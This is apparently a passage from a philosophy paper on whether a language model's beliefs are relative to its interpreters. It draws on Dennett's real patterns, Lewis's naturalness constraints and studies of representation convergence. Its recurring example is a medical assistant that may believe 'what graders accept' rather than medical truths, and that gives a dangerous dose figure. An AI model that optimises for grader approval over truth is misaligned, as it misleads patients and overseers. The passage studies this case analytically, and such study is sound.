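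The doctor and the auditor can play Alice and Bob, studying two conversations in which patients ask about ibuprofen. The doctor explains what the conversations have in common by whether the assistant believes that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys, and the auditor by whether it believes that graders accept the sentence. If each interpreter's answer can be determined from either conversation alone and accounts for everything the conversations share, then both latents are natural. The theorem then guarantees a perfect translation, in which the doctor attributes the belief about kidneys exactly when the auditor attributes the belief about graders. But the two beliefs still differ in content, so the interpreters agree on when the assistant is in a certain state and disagree about what it believes in that state.

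The theorem helps more with the question of which concepts the assistant could have. If kidney damage is a natural latent in the medical text the network learned from, it would be less surprising if the network kept track of it. G, on which the assistant has no beliefs about kidneys, would then look less plausible. Wentworth and Lorell caution, however, that natural latents do not always exist. They expect on intuitive grounds that many kinds of mind would use natural latents, but they have not proved it.

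### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. It holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one learned from pictures and another from text. Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. For each image, they found the ten others that a vision network represented most similarly. They then found the ten captions that a language model represented most similarly to the image's own caption, and measured how much the two sets overlapped. The overlap was greater for more capable language models.

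Later tests have had mixed results. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger networks can score higher on similarity by chance, because they represent each item with more numbers and have more layers for researchers to search for the best match. To correct for this, the team shuffled which captions went with which images and measured how much similarity remained. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between a language model's capability and a global measure of similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation between capability and overlap between neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

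Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the neighbours match once there are enough candidates. The overlap between a vision network's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 13.5 per cent with 1,024 items to 0.8 per cent with 15 million. Given a picture of a car, the vision network's nearest neighbour may be another car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of networks that both learned from images, or both from text, still overlapped by 35 to 62 per cent in the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1 per cent of items instead of the nearest ten, agreement between vision and language held steady as the collection grew. They infer that the two kinds of network share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions increased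 agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies conflict because they use criteria of different strength. Two networks can agree on neighbours but differ in distances, and so pass a weak test and fail a stronger one. Shi and colleagues also question both negative results. The correction for chance can remove a real trend when researchers apply it to the best match across layers. In one family of language models, it changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. The fall in overlap with larger collections is at least partly an effect of scale, since ten neighbours out of millions lie much closer to an item than ten out of a thousand. Shi and colleagues regard global convergence as an open question.

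*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that networks converge "already overwhelming" but finds no consensus about what they are converging on. The available results support the modest claim that different networks tend to sort things into similar broad groups.

### From similar networks to agreeing interpreters

If that claim holds for minds in general, ideal interpreters would start with similar concepts, and most would have no use for the concept of rabbit-parts. They would take fewer interpretations seriously, but this would not make them agree on one. T and G both use ordinary concepts, such as kidney and grader, that everyone who interprets the assistant already has.

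Similarity between networks also does not settle what their states represent, just as finding the same feature in every autoencoder would not settle whether to label it "true" or "accepted by graders". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects the hypothesis with philosophy's disjunction problem. If a state responds to two kinds of thing, something has to determine whether it represents the first, the second, or either of them. The paper recommends studying how a representation functions in the whole system, which is closer to the experiments with the graders than to a comparison of neighbours.

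Networks may also agree because they learned from the same material. Koepke and colleagues find broad agreement unsurprising because the networks share so much internet data. Likewise, two interpreters who trained on the faulty medical textbook would agree about the 100 questions it gets wrong, and both would be mistaken.

### Which comes first, the belief or the agreement?

Suppose every fully informed interpreter would settle on G. One natural explanation is that the assistant believes that graders accept the sentence about ibuprofen, that this belief shapes its answers, and that the interpreters notice. Astronomers agree that Jupiter has moons for much the same reason. On this explanation, the assistant's belief does not depend on interpretation. If the interpreters' agreement instead gives the assistant its belief, then the belief cannot explain why they agree, and something else must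 explain it.

Someone who thinks that interpreters detect beliefs can still accept that a system has a belief if and only if it is interpretable as having it. But she has to reject the stronger thesis that having a belief consists in being interpretable as having it. Ellis calls this stronger thesis constitutive interpretationism in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*.

The Bayesian example fits the view that interpreters detect beliefs that already exist. Odds of 4:1 for T measure the doctor's confidence that T is true, and they are easiest to understand if T is true or false before she finds out. This view also rules out relativism, because a belief that already exists does not depend on who is interpreting. But accepting it means giving up interpretationism as a theory of what belief is.

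A constitutive interpretationist should explain the agreement by facts that are not themselves beliefs: what the assistant writes, what it would write in other circumstances, and the standards for a good interpretation. Similarly, everyone who knows a football league's results and rules agrees on which team are champions, and no separate fact of being champions causes them to agree. The interpreters have to be hypothetical. If the assistant's belief depended on actual interpreters agreeing, the assistant would have acquired it when the doctor read the results of the experiment, too late for the belief to explain what the assistant did during the experiment.

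This is a good explanation, but it gives interpreters little role in determining what the assistant believes. A team are champions because of the results and the rules, even if nobody has added up the points. Similarly, the assistant's behaviour and the standards of interpretation fix its beliefs, and interpreters agree only as a consequence. This view is much closer to Lewis's version of interpretationism than to one that relies on interpreters' judgement.

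Whether ideally informed interpreters would converge then depends mostly on their standards. If they share these standards only through upbringing, belief might be relative to communities. The interpretationist's best answer is again that the standards are part of our concept of belief. Davidson tried to support this answer by claiming that the concept arises in communication. Ellis objects that Davidson could draw conclusions about the mind from interpretation only by assuming that minds are open to it. Ellis does not claim that this assumption is false, but argues that the little support Davidson gave for it appealed to interpretation again.

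Even if the standards are part of the concept of belief, they may be incomplete. Interpretationists have no agreed tie-breaking rule for a case in which the revised T and G make the same predictions and each does better on a different criterion. Without one, neither the assistant's behaviour nor the concept of belief gives fully informed interpreters a reason to agree.

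## Beliefs as objective patterns in behaviour

Even if fully informed interpreters never agreed, an interpretationist could deny that belief depends on who is interpreting. Perhaps the doctor and the auditor have each noticed a regularity in the assistant's answers that was there before either looked. *Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) gives an exact test for when such a regularity is real. If the assistant's beliefs are patterns that pass this test, there are neutral facts behind interpretation, and premise 5 of the relativism objection is in doubt.

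### Dennett's bar codes

Dennett prints six frames, labelled A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program made all six by filling each row with alternating groups of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, which produces five black squares side by side. It also added random errors, or noise, and the frames differ only in the amount of noise. A and C have 25 per cent, D has hardly any, and F has so much that nobody could tell it from random dots. Dennett calls the underlying pattern "bar code".

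Suppose someone wants to send one of these frames to a friend. She could report the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits, one for each dot. For frame D she could send a much shorter message by giving the repeating pattern, ten black then ten white, and listing the few exceptions. For frame F the list of exceptions would be so long that she would save nothing. On Dennett's definition, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the full listing, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He takes the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a random series as one that has no description shorter than itself.

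The sender can't cheat by agreeing with her friend to call the frame "F" and sending only that letter, because the code has to work for every possible frame. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ such frames, so naming them all would take names of up to 900 bits.

A real pattern can also be hard to see. If we rewrote frame B by replacing every four dots with one symbol, we could no longer see the bars, because groups of four do not line up with blocks of ten. Knowledge helps people see patterns, so an expert can take in a position from a real chess game at a glance but does much worse with randomly placed pieces, while a beginner finds both equally hard to remember. Similarly, the doctor sees true answers where the auditor sees only answers that match the textbook.

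### Two patterns in the same answers

Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects to be wrong fairly often. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, so his pattern is more complicated and he makes fewer mistakes. Brown claims his pattern is more real. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich with less work.

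Suppose Jones and Brown study 1,000 yes-or-no answers from a language model, which take 1,000 bits to list in full. Jones's rule takes 20 bits to state and gets 100 answers wrong. Brown's takes 295 bits and gets 30 wrong. To reproduce the answers exactly, each of them also has to say where his rule fails. Listing the exceptions by number would be inefficient, because picking out one answer in 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so Jones would need about 1,000 more bits for his 100 exceptions.

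A better code uses short signals for common events and long signals for rare ones. In the most efficient code, an event with probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits, so an event with a probability of one eighth costs 3 bits. If a rule has an error rate of e, the average cost of correcting it is therefore

H(e) = e × log₂(1/e) + (1 − e) × log₂(1/(1 − e))

bits per answer. This quantity is the entropy of the errors. It is zero for a rule that never fails and reaches 1 bit, the cost of simply giving the answer, for a rule that fails half the time. Each of Jones's errors costs 3.32 bits and each of his correct predictions costs 0.152 bits. (A fraction of a bit makes sense because one signal can cover many answers.) His corrections come to 100 × 3.32 + 900 × 0.152 = 469 bits.

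| Description | Bits for the rule | Errors | Bits for corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full listing | 0 | None | 0 | 1,000 |
| Jones's pattern | 20 | 100 | 469 | 489 |
| Brown's pattern | 295 | 30 | 194 | 489 |

Both patterns cut the description to just under half its length, so both are real. Brown's rule is 275 bits longer than Jones's, but his corrections take 275 fewer bits. The two patterns still conflict. Even if all 30 of Brown's errors are among Jones's 100, their rules give opposite answers to the 70 questions that only Jones gets wrong.

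Which pattern is more useful depends on the user. Over 1,000 bets of £1 at even odds, Jones gains £800 and Brown gains £940. But if Brown needs twice as long to work out each bet, Jones can make 2,000 bets in the same time and gain £1,600. Dennett thinks there may be no grounds for saying that one of them is right and the other wrong.

The tie in this example would not last, because each man states his rule once but has to keep correcting it as more answers come in. Over 10,000 answers with the same error rates, Jones would need 4,710 bits and Brown only 2,239. Two patterns can stay tied in the long run only if their corrections take the same number of bits per answer, as with T and G, which both fail on 5 per cent of the questions.

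### Choosing a pattern and making one

The realist replies to the relativist that an interpreter chooses which pattern to use but does not make it. Suppose the doctor and the auditor have exchanged files, so that both have the medical facts and the textbook, and that all 1,000 questions had yes-or-no answers. T and G each take a few bits to state, and each needs 286 bits to correct its errors. The auditor can check this for T as easily as the doctor can. He may prefer to use G to predict the assistant's answers, but he has to admit that 95 per cent of them are true. The realist also has no trouble with two identical copies of the assistant, since both patterns are present in each copy, whoever interprets it.

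Dennett uses astrology to distinguish a real pattern from one that exists only in an observer's mind. Astrologers have an elaborate system of patterns they think they see in events. People have got rich by selling those patterns to others, but nobody has got rich by betting on them. Bets based on belief attributions would tend to succeed, and this would be true even if everybody stopped attributing beliefs.

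This rules out the crudest form of relativism, on which an attribution is true for an interpreter simply because she makes it. Suppose an interpreter claimed that the assistant believes the opposite of whatever it says and that it wants to tell patients what it believes. She would lose nearly every bet on what it will say, and her interpretation would be wrong for her as well as for everyone else.

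### Ella and the assistant

Dennett then makes a concession that weakens the reply. Brown and Jones now have rival interpretations of a woman called Ella. They agree about the general shape of her beliefs and desires but not about every detail, and sometimes their predictions differ. In the most dramatic case, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, that doesn't necessarily show that Brown's interpretation is better, because Jones can put his error down to noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Over the years, each may be right many times when the other is wrong, with no pattern in these successes that would help either of them improve. There would then be two "different, but equally real, patterns discernible in the noisy world", and no deeper fact about which interpretation described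 Ella's real beliefs.

Dennett thinks an interpreter can't explain away some failures like this. If Jones insists that Ella took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, and then has to invent a fantasy of hers to explain why, his interpretation is wrong. Dennett also accepts that a close look at the last moments before a decision would favour one prediction, but he thinks anyone who looked that closely would be describing Ella as a mechanism and no longer interpreting her.

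The same problem could arise with the medical assistant. One of the 100 disputed questions might ask for the highest safe dose of a drug, for which the textbook gives a dangerous figure. T predicts that the assistant will give the safe figure, and G predicts that it will give the dangerous one. The company needs to know which answer to expect, but each interpretation has been right on 50 of the disputed questions, and one more answer will not refute either.

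A footnote in *Real Patterns* describes two people who agree exactly about what a machine will do but disagree about which program it is running, and therefore about which of its outputs are errors. No prediction could settle their disagreement, and Dennett holds that there is no answer to which program it really is. Similarly, G and the revised T, on which the assistant trusts the graders about medicine, could predict the same answers but differ on which of those answers come from false beliefs.

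Someone who wants a deeper fact could look for it inside the network. As Dennett describes him, Jerry Fodor thinks that a pattern of beliefs is real only if it also exists as a pattern of structures in the brain, where it would be clearer than it is in behaviour. If the assistant's makers found that the network first computed the true answer and that a later step sometimes replaced it with the textbook's, Fodor would have a reason to prefer T. Dennett answers that behaviour can follow a pattern without a clean copy of it anywhere inside the system. He illustrates this with a second set of frames, which look like bar code. He made them by starting with blurred bands of black dots, then repeatedly picking three dots in a column at random and giving all three the majority colour. Sharp edges appeared although nobody had printed any. So T could still describe a real pattern even if the makers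 found no such step in the network.

### Davidson's refusal

Davidson names Dennett among the philosophers who think that an agent's attitudes are less real if several theories of the agent are equally good. Davidson rejects this inference, using his comparison with measuring scales. Dennett thinks this kind of comparison is flawed because two scales never lead to opposite bets, whereas Brown and Jones disagree about whether Ella will live.

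According to Curry, Davidson thought that Dennett had given no reason to deny that there are objective grounds for choosing between conflicting attributions. Davidson also considered Dennett's emphasis on prediction something of a distraction. He expected intelligibility to settle the choice between attributions that predict equally well.

Davidson has a point, because the bar codes show only that two conflicting patterns can be equally real in a set of dots. Reaching the same conclusion about beliefs takes a further step, and Dennett claims only that his view of them is quite possibly right, because a parallel view is demonstrably right in simpler cases. But Davidson's refusal also needs support. A second criterion makes an exact tie less likely but does not exclude one, and it gives interpreters something else to weigh differently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Dennett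 in 2018 as still holding that there can always be "a tie for first" between two interpretations. He added that one of them sometimes turns out to be substantially better, but advised readers not to count on it.

### Are such ties negligible for language models?

Dennett is confident that such ties between interpretations hardly matter for human beings because he thinks a system with richer connections to the world fits fewer interpretations. We say that a thermostat's states are about the temperature of a room, but the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train just as well if someone connected it differently. If the device could also see people shivering and shop for fuel, it would be of little use for anything except heating a room.

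Some features of language models support the same optimism. They answer questions on almost any subject, so an interpretation of one can be tested far more than an interpretation of a thermostat. Their makers can also collect as many answers as they like, which breaks accidental ties between interpretations. If T fails on 5 per cent of answers and G on 6 per cent, then after a million answers the description that uses G will be about 41,000 bits longer.

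But a tie between T and G would result from how the assistant was trained. The graders rewarded answers that they took to be true, so the two interpretations agree wherever the graders were right. For every medical belief the assistant has on T, it has a belief on G about what graders accept. People also learn from teachers who reward right answers, but they also act on what they learn in other ways. A nurse who believes that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys may stop taking it herself. A medical assistant that only exchanges text with patients has fewer such connections to the world, so in this respect it is closer to the thermostat. It would be harder to make two interpretations fit an assistant that also ordered drugs, read blood tests and changed its orders in response to the results.

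Language models are also noisy. If small changes in wording change a model's answers, its interpreters have to allow for more errors, and more patterns will fit its behaviour about equally well. So Dennett's confidence about human beings does not extend to a system that only chats, though it may extend to some agents.

### Length depends on the language

A description is long or short only in some language, and this threatens the claim that patterns are objective. Mathematicians measure how far data can be compressed by their Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces them. The same data x may need a longer program in one programming language than in another. But for any two general-purpose languages there is a constant c such that, for all data,

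|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c

This is because we can always put a translator in front of a program written in the other language. The translator has a fixed length, however much data the program produces.

A fixed length can still be large, as it was before the doctor and the auditor exchanged files. The doctor knew the medicine but not the textbook, so she could state T briefly. To state G, she would have had to list the 100 questions on which the textbook departs from the truth, which takes 469 bits. With the 286 bits of corrections, she would have needed about 755 bits for G. The auditor had only the textbook, so he could state G briefly but would have needed about 755 bits for T. Each could describe the assistant more briefly using their own interpretation, which looks like relativity to an interpreter.

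The realist can reply that 755 is still less than 1,000, so even in the doctor's terms G was a real pattern. The translator's length is also fixed, while the rule's savings grow with the data. A rule with 5 per cent errors saves about 0.71 bits per answer, so it would make up for even a 5,000-bit translator after some 7,000 answers. Speakers of two languages may therefore disagree about whether a pattern exists when they have only a few answers, but they will agree once they have enough.

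This defence works for the question of which patterns exist but not which is best. T and G have the same error rate, so the difference in length between their descriptions does not grow with the number of answers. Which description is shorter can therefore depend on whether the language has a short word for "true" or for "accepted by graders", however many answers there are. A realist who wanted to use length to choose between them would have to show that one language was the right one to measure in, for instance because its basic words stood for natural properties.

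### Too many patterns

A second technical worry is that the test counts too many patterns as real. McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, points out that we can divide any data set into a pattern and a remainder in endlessly many ways, and that scientists often accept several divisions at once. Sea level is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, which oceanographers attribute to the Earth's rotation. It is also about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because the Earth's mass is unevenly distributed, and about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end. The more complicated of these patterns fit the measurements more closely. McAllister argues that nobody has found a satisfactory way to separate real patterns from spurious ones, and concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are. If all patterns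 are real, describing a real pattern would not count in favour of T or G.

Part of the answer is that dividing data need not compress them. If we subtract an arbitrary series from the assistant's answers, the remainder is usually as irregular as the answers were, and we have to describe the series as well. Dennett's test therefore excludes the great majority of McAllister's divisions. But it admits some very odd patterns. One is the rule that the assistant gives true answers to the first 500 questions and the textbook's answers to the rest. If the 50 true and 50 mistaken answers to the disputed questions are spread evenly, this rule also predicts 950 answers correctly, and it takes only a few more bits to state than T. As an interpretation, it implies that the assistant abandons all its medical beliefs halfway through the test.

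Ladyman recounts in *Patterns All The Way Up* that Dennett introduced real patterns to vindicate the attribution of attitudes, and that he and Don Ross, both philosophers of science, extended the idea to science as a whole in 2007. They tried to make the test for a real pattern stricter by also requiring the pattern to be indispensable, meaning that a description of the world would be incomplete without it. Suñé and Martínez argue that Ladyman and Ross's account fails to enforce this requirement.

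If somebody found a way to enforce the stricter test, the odd rule would fail, because anyone who knows what T and G predict can already work out what it predicts. But T and G would both pass. With T alone, the doctor needs 286 bits of corrections. If she uses G as well, she knows that the assistant always gives the shared answer when the two agree, so she needs only 1 bit for each of the 100 disputed questions. Leaving out either interpretation would take her back to 286 bits. So a stricter test can reduce the number of patterns without settling the dispute between the doctor and the auditor.

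### Which pattern is the belief?

The description that combines T and G is the shortest, at about 100 bits plus the two rules. It predicts the assistant's answer when medicine and the textbook agree, but does no better than a coin toss when they differ. If a system's beliefs were given by whichever description compressed its behaviour most, we would have to read the assistant's beliefs off this one. But this description doesn't settle the disagreement between the doctor and the auditor, because it fits an assistant with beliefs about kidneys and one with beliefs about graders equally well.

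Being a belief therefore takes more than compression. Dennett makes a similar point about abstract objects. His "lost sock center" is the centre of the smallest sphere that would contain every sock he has ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but we take only the centre of gravity seriously, because it helps us represent real forces. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, finds that even in physics, real patterns explain only part of how objects described at different scales are related.

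A company could rely on either T or G to predict its assistant, so usefulness rules out the sock centre but does not decide between T and G. The realist can therefore tell the doctor that she did not invent the pattern she found, and that the auditor would be mistaken to deny it. But she originally claimed that the assistant believes ibuprofen can harm the kidneys, which is true only if "believes" picks out the pattern T describes rather than the one G describes. Dennett writes that the choice between two such patterns would be up to the observer, who would make it on "idiosyncratic pragmatic grounds". If that choice also settles which pattern counts as the belief, relativism about belief is compatible with complete objectivity about patterns. Curry holds a view of this kind, on which an interpreter's own model of belief selects the pattern. To avoid it, a realist has to find something in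 the patterns themselves, or in the meaning of "belief", that selects the same pattern for every interpreter.

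## Naturalness and eligibility as grounds for choosing between interpretations

Lewis thought that some contents are by their nature better candidates for belief than others, and that a preference for the better candidates is part of what "belief" means. If either T or G is the better candidate, that holds for both the doctor and the auditor, and premise 5 of the relativism objection is false.

### Lewis's constraints

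*Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023) reconstructs the theory from about a dozen articles that Lewis wrote over two decades. The theory starts from folk psychology, the largely unspoken theory people use to explain and predict one another. Beliefs and desires are whatever inner states come close enough to filling the roles that folk psychology describes. Two groups of principles then determine what those states are about.

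The principles of fit concern causes and effects. For example, an intention to raise one's hand should typically make the hand go up. In a simplified version, a function P gives the subject's probabilities before any evidence, and a function U gives its basic values. P and U fit the subject if, for every possible body of evidence e, receiving e would put it in a state that causes the behaviour with the highest expected value, calculated from U and from P updated on e. This includes evidence the subject never receives. A man who would run away from a clown fears clowns even if he never meets one. T and G therefore have to fit the assistant's 1,000 answers and also what it would write in conversations nobody has had.

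The principles of humanity apply directly to contents. They favour attitudes that we would find reasonable in someone who had lived the subject's life. A basic craving for a saucer of mud is unintelligible, some hypotheses are too far-fetched to take seriously before there is any evidence, and some contents are too gerrymandered to be likely objects of belief. On Elliott's reading, fit matters most, and these principles are mainly used to choose between interpretations that fit equally well.

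Elliott argues that several objections to Lewis rest on misreadings. In 2019 Hattiangadi presented the theory as an election with three voters, who rank interpretations by how well they suit Karl's evidence, how well they make sense of his behaviour, and how natural their contents are. These rankings leave out what Karl would have done if his evidence had been different, which Lewis's principle of fit depends on. Elliott also rejects Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's charge that Lewis needs a theorem deriving beliefs from preferences, since Lewis never claimed that preferences alone fix beliefs. An interpreter doesn't have to settle Karl's evidence before his beliefs either, because folk psychology defines experiences, beliefs, desires and intentions together. And Lewis didn't want to make Karl as rational as possible, because according to folk psychology people are only roughly rational.

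Lewis also came to think that his 1974 paper was "too behaviouristic" because it interpreted Karl in isolation. On his considered view, a state is a certain belief because of what it typically does in Karl's kind, so Karl might believe himself a fool even if the best interpretation of Karl alone left that belief out. Suppose the medical assistant is one of twenty that the company has trained, each on a different faulty textbook. If the same sort of state usually accompanies true answers in all twenty, whatever mistakes their textbooks make, Lewis would have a reason to prefer T for this assistant too. If it usually accompanies the answers in each assistant's own textbook, he would have a reason to prefer G. But someone has to decide whether the assistant's kind is those twenty models, all chatbots or all language models, and the choice could change the result.

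In a letter, Lewis described his view as like Davidson's but "without his emphasis on the interpreter". On this view, folk psychology supplies the constraints, and an interpreter can only apply them well or badly. But Lewis only sketched both groups of principles, and he thought folk psychology gave little definite guidance on rare or strange cases, which may well include language models.

### Bent interpretations

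Fit alone rules out far too few interpretations. Under a definition close to Nelson Goodman's original, something is "grue" if it is green and somebody has examined it, or blue and nobody ever will. Every emerald that anyone has examined is both green and grue. Weatherson's *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* uses green and grue to illustrate Lewis's general method for constructing rival interpretations. Here the method pairs each possible world in which all emeralds are green with the nearest world in which they are all grue, and swaps the two throughout the subject's probabilities and values. The subject's evidence and behaviour are the same in both worlds of each pair, so the new interpretation fits exactly as well as the old one.

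We can bend T in the same way. On bent T, the assistant believes that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys of people whom somebody examines but strengthens the kidneys of everyone else, and it has desires bent to match. Any answer it gives that counted against bent T would also count against T.

Lewis proposed a remedy in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) and *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). The more natural a content is, the more eligible it is for belief, so the subject believes that emeralds are green and not that they are grue. As Williams (2011) explains in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, Lewis took some properties, such as mass and charge, to be perfectly natural, and counted any other property as less natural the longer its shortest definition in terms of those. Grue is less natural than green because its definition must include definitions of green and blue and a clause about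 which things have been examined.

Philosophers disagree about whether Lewis also applied this constraint directly to words. On the usual reading, a word means the most natural property that is more or less consistent with how people use it. Schwarz (2014), in *Against magnetism*, finds no evidence that Lewis held this view. Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride answered that Lewis's earlier work explained only how whole sentences get their truth conditions, and that naturalness fixes what individual words refer to. Schwarz, in *Lewis on magnetism*, remains unconvinced, partly because the view gives sensible results only for very expressive languages, a limitation Lewis's own account does not have.

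Weatherson takes a middle position. He thinks naturalness affects which beliefs are reasonable, that reasonableness affects which beliefs a charitable interpretation attributes, and that people's beliefs determine what their words mean. "Use plus naturalness" is a rule of thumb that can fail in extreme cases. If someone says "The beer is in the fridge" and his friend walks to the fridge, we can't interpret the sentence as a claim about some mathematical structure, however natural that structure is, because the friend's walk would then make no sense.

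The same reasoning weakens one defence of G, which makes the assistant truthful by giving its words an unusual meaning. Patients who read the assistant's warning stop taking ibuprofen, and this makes sense only if they take the warning to be about kidneys. If the meaning of a sentence depends on a convention between its writers and readers, the assistant's sentence is about kidneys, not graders. A defender of G can still claim that the assistant, like an actor, writes sentences about kidneys without having any beliefs about them.

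### Which contents are more natural?

Neither T nor G attributes contents that are bent in the way "grue" is. Naturalness therefore rules out the bent versions of T and G, but the choice between T and G themselves is much harder to settle.

Weatherson distinguishes two kinds of naturalness that Lewis treated as one. A property is metaphysically natural if it marks a real similarity or appears in laws of nature. It is epistemically natural if we may reasonably generalise about it from observed cases without first learning that it supports such generalisations. A property can be natural in one sense but not the other. Colours are not especially natural metaphysically, but anyone can reasonably generalise about the colour of emeralds. However, someone who did not know that being an electron is highly natural metaphysically could not reasonably infer the mass of one electron from the mass of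 another.

T is probably more metaphysically natural than G. Williams mentions the common judgement that biological kinds are more natural than artefacts, and by that standard kidneys should be more natural than a company's scoring decisions. But Weatherson argues that beliefs depend on epistemic naturalness, and G may be just as natural in that sense. The things graders accept have little real similarity, but someone who had seen a few hundred scores could reasonably predict the next one.

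Even a complete ranking of properties would not be enough, because Lewis needs to rank whole interpretations. Williams illustrates the difficulty with three interpretations, A, B and C, of a language with only three descriptive words:

| | "Rock" | "Tree" | "Human" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most natural meaning | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Least natural meaning | C | A | B |

A beats B on two words, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so a majority of words gives no overall winner. We could avoid this by measuring the length of each definition and adding up the lengths. But when two interpretations use different numbers of concepts, as T and G do, the total and the average can rank them differently. I use invented figures here because nobody has defined a kidney in the vocabulary of physics. Suppose T needed three concepts, each with a definition 12 symbols long, and G needed two,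 each with a definition 15 symbols long. G would have the smaller total, 30 symbols against 36, but T would have the smaller average, 12 against 15. The doctor could use the average and the auditor the total, and both would be measuring naturalness.

### The weight of eligibility

Unnatural contents sometimes fit better. Suppose the assistant answers a new batch of questions, and T predicts 90 per cent of the answers. A patched rival says that the assistant has beliefs about medicine for drugs whose names begin with A to M, and beliefs about graders for the rest. It predicts 96 per cent. Give T an eligibility of 0.8 and the patched rival 0.5, and let an interpretation's score be

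score = fit + w × eligibility

where w is the weight of eligibility compared with fit.

| Weight w | T: fit 0.90, eligibility 0.8 | Patched rival: fit 0.96, eligibility 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| 0.2 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 0.3 | 1.14 | 1.11 |

T scores 0.06 lower on fit and 0.3w higher on eligibility, so its total score is higher only if w is above 0.2. An interpreter who sets w at 0.1 will therefore disagree with one who sets it at 0.3 about what the assistant believes.

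On Elliott's reading, humanity only breaks ties, so it needs no weight. But strict tie-breaking would make the patched rival correct if it fitted even slightly better, however contrived its contents. An interpretationist could reply that folk psychology requires only rough rationality, so 90 and 96 per cent are both good enough and count as a tie. That would make T correct again, but somebody would have to decide how close two scores must be to count as tied, and the choice matters because a margin of 5 percentage points favours the rival while a margin of 10 favours T.

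On the original 1,000 questions, T and G fit equally well, so interpreters can choose between them only by the principles of humanity, which may conflict. T's contents are probably more metaphysically natural. But someone might think it more reasonable for a system with the assistant's history to form beliefs about graders, since it received a score for its answers but never met a patient. The interpreters then have to weigh natural contents against reasonable ones.

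Lewis would look to folk psychology to set the weight. If everyone who has the concept of belief tacitly relies on roughly the same weight, an interpreter who uses a different one is mistaken, and relativism fails. If folk psychology leaves the weight open, the doctor and the auditor can again disagree without either making an error. Even then, Lewis's theory points to indeterminacy rather than relativity. In his 1974 paper, when interpretations tie for best, the truth is indeterminate between them, and he was comfortable with indeterminacy in unusual cases.

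### Making the subject reasonable

In his later book *The Metaphysics of Representation*, Williams proposes a single standard that includes all the others, which would leave interpreters with less to weigh. According to Siantonas (*Knowledge and Content*, 2023), Williams holds that the correct interpretation makes an agent as rational as possible, and he tries to stay mostly neutral about the details of what rationality requires. Bent interpretations then fail because they would have the agent unreasonably conclude from green emeralds that all emeralds are grue, so naturalness does not have to be scored separately.

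This moves the dispute to what would be reasonable for the assistant. Elliott describes Williams's theory as having two stages. The first fixes the agent's evidence and options independently of its beliefs, and the second finds the beliefs and desires that make the agent most rational. The doctor might count the medical text the network trained on as the assistant's evidence, in which case beliefs about kidneys look reasonable. The auditor might count only the graders' scores, which are better evidence about graders. Perhaps neither is evidence, because training changes the network's weights without presenting it with reasons. Interpreters need to settle this at the first stage before they can use the second to choose between T and G.

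Timothy Williamson proposes a different single standard, on which the correct interpretation is the one that attributes the most knowledge to the agent. Just counting true beliefs gives another tie, because T and G attribute equally many to the assistant. Siantonas would choose the interpretation that gives the agent the best dispositions to acquire knowledge. He thinks a traveller more likely believes station timetables than staff gossip, even if the timetables are sometimes wrong. His theory could favour G, because a grader's score shows exactly what the grader accepted but is only a fairly good guide to medicine. It could favour T if the assistant learned its medicine mainly from reliable text. Either way, the answer would depend on how the network was trained, not on who was interpreting it.

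### Preferences and irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an interpretationist can't replace naturalness with simplicity and accept the simplest interpretation that fits. This fails even for an observer who knows the agent's policy, meaning what it would do in every situation. They explain a policy by a pair of a reward function R, which scores each action by how much the agent wants it, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with the policy if applying p to R produces that policy.

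For any reward function at all, some planner makes the pair compatible. The following pairs would all produce the medical assistant's answers:

| Pair | What the assistant wants | How it acts on this |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | To inform patients | Mostly rationally |
| Reversed | To misinform patients | By reliably doing the opposite of what would serve its aim |
| Greedy | To write exactly what it writes | By choosing the answer with the highest reward |
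| Indifferent | Nothing | By writing the same answers whatever it wants |

Suppose the assistant can either warn a patient or reassure him. The ordinary pair scores the warning 1 and reassurance 0, and its planner picks the higher score. The reversed pair scores the warning −1 and reassurance 0, and its planner picks the lower score. The assistant gives the warning under both pairs.

Preferring simpler pairs does not rule out the strange ones. Anyone who has a compatible pair can work out the policy from it, so no pair can have a much shorter description than the policy. The greedy pair adds only a short instruction to the policy, which is to give a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else. The greedy and indifferent pairs are therefore among the simplest available. The reversed pair is about as simple as the ordinary one, since it only adds two minus signs.

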